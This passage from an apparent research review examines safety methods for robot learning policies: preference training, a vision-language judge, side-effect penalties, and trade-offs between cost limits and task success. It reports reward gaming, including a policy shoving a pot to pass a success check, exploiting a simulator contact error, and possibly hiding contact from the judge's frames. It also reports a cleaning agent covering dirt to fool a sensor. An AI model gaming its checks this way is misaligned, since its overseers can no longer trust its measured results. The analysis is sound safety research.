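| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitating random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitating random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitating safe successes, mainly from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| Preference pairs, drawn uniformly | 98.5% | 87.5% |
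| Preference pairs, balanced across tasks (average of three runs) | 98.7% | 90.8% |

The unsafe run in each pair seems to provide useful information, because imitating safe runs alone helped less. But the three balanced training runs varied, reaching 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. The weakest was barely better than the best imitation method, which was trained only once.

Uniform pairs also reduced harm in some tasks but increased it in others. Successes that broke a rule fell from 15 to 6 in the task with the bowl on a small dish, which supplied over a third of the pairs. Such successes rose from 1 to 5 in another task and from 9 to 11 in the one with the bowl beside a cookie box. Balancing the pairs mostly removed this effect, but those runs also trained for longer and used different batches, so balancing may not fully explain the change.

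The same rules were used to label the training pairs and to score the tests. The detailed results give success, rule-breaking and severity for each task, but no measure from outside those rules. If a policy learned to avoid nudging the cookie box, but did so by twisting the robot's wrist too hard, it would look like an improvement. Fan and colleagues say that transfer to other kinds of violation, or to other sets of tasks, has not been tested.

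A first check would take little work if the test episodes were saved, because the unused limit on contact torque could be applied to them as a held-out measure. An increase in torque violations would suggest a shift to another kind of harm.

Preference training also requires a safe success to pair with each unsafe one. Three cookie-box layouts had no safe successes, so they contributed no pairs. Overall, 32 of the 202 unsafe successes had no safe counterpart.

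### Using a vision-language model as the judge

A model that can interpret images could look for harm that no written rule covers. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model as one of several ways to score how cleanly a robot carries out a task, but its main results use contact data from the simulator.

The method builds on a kind of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the policy attempts the same scene several times, here eight, and learns from the differences between the attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, a reward for success alone gives it nothing to compare. Deng and colleagues add a quality score q between 0 and 1:

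reward = success + 0.2 × q

Success is 1 or 0, so a success with the lowest q scores 1.0 and still beats a failure with the highest q, which scores 0.2. By default, q depends on the robot's hardest contact with anything other than the object it has to handle. In a task in which two arms lift a pot, q falls linearly from 1 with no such contact to 0 at an impulse of 10 newton-seconds. A gentle push of 0.5 newton-seconds therefore lowers the reward by only 0.01, even if it topples a bottle.

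The judge, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL, closes that gap. It receives eight still frames from an attempt and decides whether the robot collided with anything other than the pot. It is instructed to count any touch, however light, that displaces another object, and to compare the positions of all objects at the start and end. An attempt that left a bottle toppled would lose the full 0.2, even if another object had knocked the bottle over.

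The instructions also exempt gripping the pot from counting as a collision, "no matter how firm" the grip, and the default contact score ignores the handled object too. A robot that crushed an egg while lifting it would get full marks for quality under both.

Deng and colleagues checked the judge against simulator data from 256 attempts:

| | Judge reports no collision | Judge reports a collision |
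|---|---|---|
| No contact (148 attempts) | 142 | 6 |
| Contact (108 attempts) | 48 | 60 |

The judge rarely raised a false alarm but missed 44% of the attempts with contact, and a quarter of the attempts it passed as clean had contact. These misses roughly halve the incentive to avoid contact. A clean attempt earns an average quality bonus of about 0.19 and one with contact about 0.09, a difference of roughly 0.10 instead of the intended 0.20. Consistent misses are more dangerous than random ones, which would only slow learning, because a policy could learn to touch things between frames or behind its own arm, where contact would not lower its bonus.

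The available evidence doesn't show this happening. When Deng and colleagues trained with the judge on the pot-lifting task, collision quality improved according to the simulator's contact measures, which weren't used in that training. However, the judge gave the weakest gains of the three collision scores they tried, and they tested it on only one task. A more direct test would be to measure the share of contacts the judge misses before and after training.

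The main experiments include a clear case of a robot policy gaming its reward. The robot has to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the success check looks only at where the can and pot end up, so the robot can also succeed by shoving the pot towards the can. Deng and colleagues trained each method five times and counted successful attempts in which the pot moved at least 10 cm:

| Training | Shoves in simulation, range over five runs | Shoves on a physical robot |
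|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.7% to 7.0% | 1 of 25 |
| RL-ZVP, which uses the policy's own uncertainty | 0.6% to 20.0% | 5 of 25 |
| Success plus contact quality | 0.6% to 1.3% | 0 of 25 |

The contact score nearly eliminated the shove because the robot was not supposed to touch the pot. For the physical test, Deng and colleagues chose versions of each policy that were prone to shoving. The difference between 0 in 25 and 1 in 25 means little, but the difference from RL-ZVP is harder to explain by chance.

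They also found that a strong contact in the simulator could push the pot unrealistically far, which helped the shove pass the success check. Training had therefore exploited an error in simulated contact, although the exploit earned reward rather than satisfying a safety cost.

### Training in riskier scenes

When Zhang and colleagues trained their policy in simplified rooms without risky situations, its average cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.854 to 5.01, more than twice the training limit.

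The scenes mattered about as much as the training method. FLaRe, the reward-only method, had an average cost of 4.755 on the same task when safety penalties were added to its reward. Constrained training in simplified rooms therefore did no better than this simpler technique.

Training in the full houses may have helped partly by making the policy more competent in general, because the simplified scenes also had only one room and policies trained in them succeeded less often. A cleaner comparison would keep the full houses and remove only the tight corners, fragile collections and other risky features.

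Training on more varied scenes helps when the policy hasn't encountered a situation, but not when the cost function omits a type of harm. If the cost function ignores a lone vase in an open room, training in a thousand such rooms won't teach the policy to avoid the vase. The extra training could make the policy more likely to exploit the cost function, because it gets more practice at finding routes that aren't penalized.

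### Penalising side effects in general

Side-effect penalties are meant to reduce harm without requiring designers to list every harm. They penalize the robot for changing what is possible in the world, on the assumption that breaking a bottle rules out more possibilities than moving it does.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure how easily the robot could still reach every other state of the world. Write R(x → y) for the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the robot is already there, shrinks with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the robot can never get there. The penalty is the average, over all states y, of

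max(0, R(baseline → y) − R(current → y))

where the baseline is a comparison state, such as the one the world would be in if the robot had done nothing.

Suppose a bottle can stand in nine places on a counter or lie broken on the floor, which makes ten states. If we ignore the shrinkage with distance, the robot can reach all ten states while the bottle is intact but only one after it breaks, so the penalty for breaking it is 0.9. Sliding the bottle to another place incurs no penalty, because the robot can slide it back. The penalty therefore distinguishes a harmless nudge from a breakage, which the 5 mm displacement rule can't do. Nobody has to say that bottles are fragile, as long as the model of the world includes that fact.

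Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), replaces states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be chosen at random. For each one, let Qᵢ(a) be the total that the robot could still collect after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) the total after doing nothing for a step. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

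divided by a scaling factor and multiplied by a weight. If one auxiliary reward depends on an upright bottle and is worth 0.8, breaking the bottle adds 0.8 to the sum. The absolute value means that the robot also pays for gaining abilities, which discourages it from seizing more control than the task needs. But if none of the auxiliary rewards depends on the bottle, breaking it is free, and the old problem of choosing what to count returns.

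The choice of baseline causes most of the known failures. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, so it may interfere with people to keep things as they were. Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted solves that problem but can produce offsetting, where the robot undoes its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the robot, so a penalty on differences from that outcome can lead the robot to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

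The stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing from the current state. Once the vase is safe, it stays safe if the robot does nothing, so the robot has no reason to put it back. The robot also has little reason to undo its own changes. If it is penalized for opening an oven door, closing the door later doesn't cancel the penalty.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for many household tasks. If a robot is pouring from a kettle, doing nothing may mean continuing to pour. Flooding the counter would then match the baseline, and stopping in time would count as a side effect. Where doing nothing is harmless, a heavy penalty weight favours a robot that stays still.

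Both original papers tested their methods in small gridworlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects there, with a modest loss in performance.

None of these three papers tested a robot arm, for which the calculation is much harder. Ten objects that can each be in 100 positions have 10²⁰ joint arrangements, so a robot would have to estimate reachability with a learned model. If that model classified a cracked glass as intact, the penalty for cracking it would be zero. The penalty is also low by design for reversible harm. For example, a robot that pins someone's hand for a minute and then lets go may have left every future state reachable.

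### Does a constraint stop only the loopholes its designer knew about?

In the cleaning gridworld described earlier, Osei knew both ways to fool the dirt sensor before writing the cost. The cost worked because covering a patch of dirt raises the sensor score by 1 but incurs a penalty of 2, for a net loss of 1. With any weight below 1, covering dirt would still have increased the total reward, ignoring the extra guidance reward that Osei used to speed up learning.

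Suppose Osei had known only about covering. The sensor score would then split into

sensor score gained = dirt delivered + dirt covered + dirt still carried

and the cost would miss the last term. The damage would be small, because the robot can carry only one piece at a time. But suppose the robot could also sweep dirt into a corner that the sensor doesn't cover. It could then clear all four patches from the sensor's view at zero cost and deliver nothing. Osei's guarantee about the true result would no longer hold.

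The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list of loopholes, and there is no such list for a kitchen. Osei notes that the proof relies on every piece of dirt having one of three outcomes, and cautions against assuming that it carries over to other environments.

The demonstrations of honest cleaning also mattered. There were only 20, but they made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its performance fell back towards that of the agent trained without the cost. Demonstrations have an advantage because the people recording them need to know what good cleaning looks like, but not how a robot might cheat.

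The evidence is also thin. Osei trained and tested on one fixed layout, and the results come from a single final run of each agent. Osei writes in the discussion that the constrained agent no longer abandoned dirt, but it was still carrying a piece when the episode ended. The figures for the unconstrained agent are also slightly inconsistent. Its sensor reading rose from 20 clean cells to 23, a gain of 3, but the check of the accounting formula lists a gain of 2.

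For a physical robot, the closest parallel is the shoved pot. The contact score that stopped the shoving penalised contact with anything except the can and wasn't written specifically to prevent shoving. A broad cost can block a loophole that its designers didn't have in mind if the loophole involves something the cost already measures.

### What stricter costs do to task success

A stricter cost does not always make a robot less successful. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the outcome depended heavily on how training applied the cost. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average cost:

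| Task | Task reward alone | Penalties built into the reward | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Adding penalties to the reward lowered the policy's success rate on the hardest task by 15.5 percentage points, and the cost was still more than twice that of constrained training. On the pick-up task, the penalties didn't reduce the cost at all. Constrained training did better on both success and cost in every task, perhaps because a robot that stops getting stuck in corners also finds more objects.

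Deng and colleagues varied the weight on contact quality. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, any success still scores higher than any failure. On the can-and-pot task, the policy matched the success-only method with at least 41% fewer attempts at each of these weights, and the gain in quality rose from 7 to 13 points as the weight increased. At a weight of 2, a clean failure can score higher than a rough success, and the policy never reached the target. The same weight worked well on the pot-lifting task, where quality rose by 26 points, so the safe range differs between tasks.

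A policy trained to rank success first will break a vase if it can't complete the task otherwise, whereas a strict cost limit can make it leave the task unfinished. Neither approach is right for every household job. Leaving a cup on the shelf is better than breaking the vase beside it, but removing a burning pan is worth scratching the hob.

Success falls most when the penalties also block movements the task needs, as with the combined movement penalties mentioned earlier, or when no safe way of doing the task is known. Where π0.5 could already complete a task safely from the same starting layout, preference training only had to make the safe version more common, and success fell by less than one percentage point. In the kitchen drawer task, every success broke a rule, so there would be no safe runs to prefer. A stricter cost on that task would mostly lower the success rate, unless training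 found a method that none of the nine policies had used.
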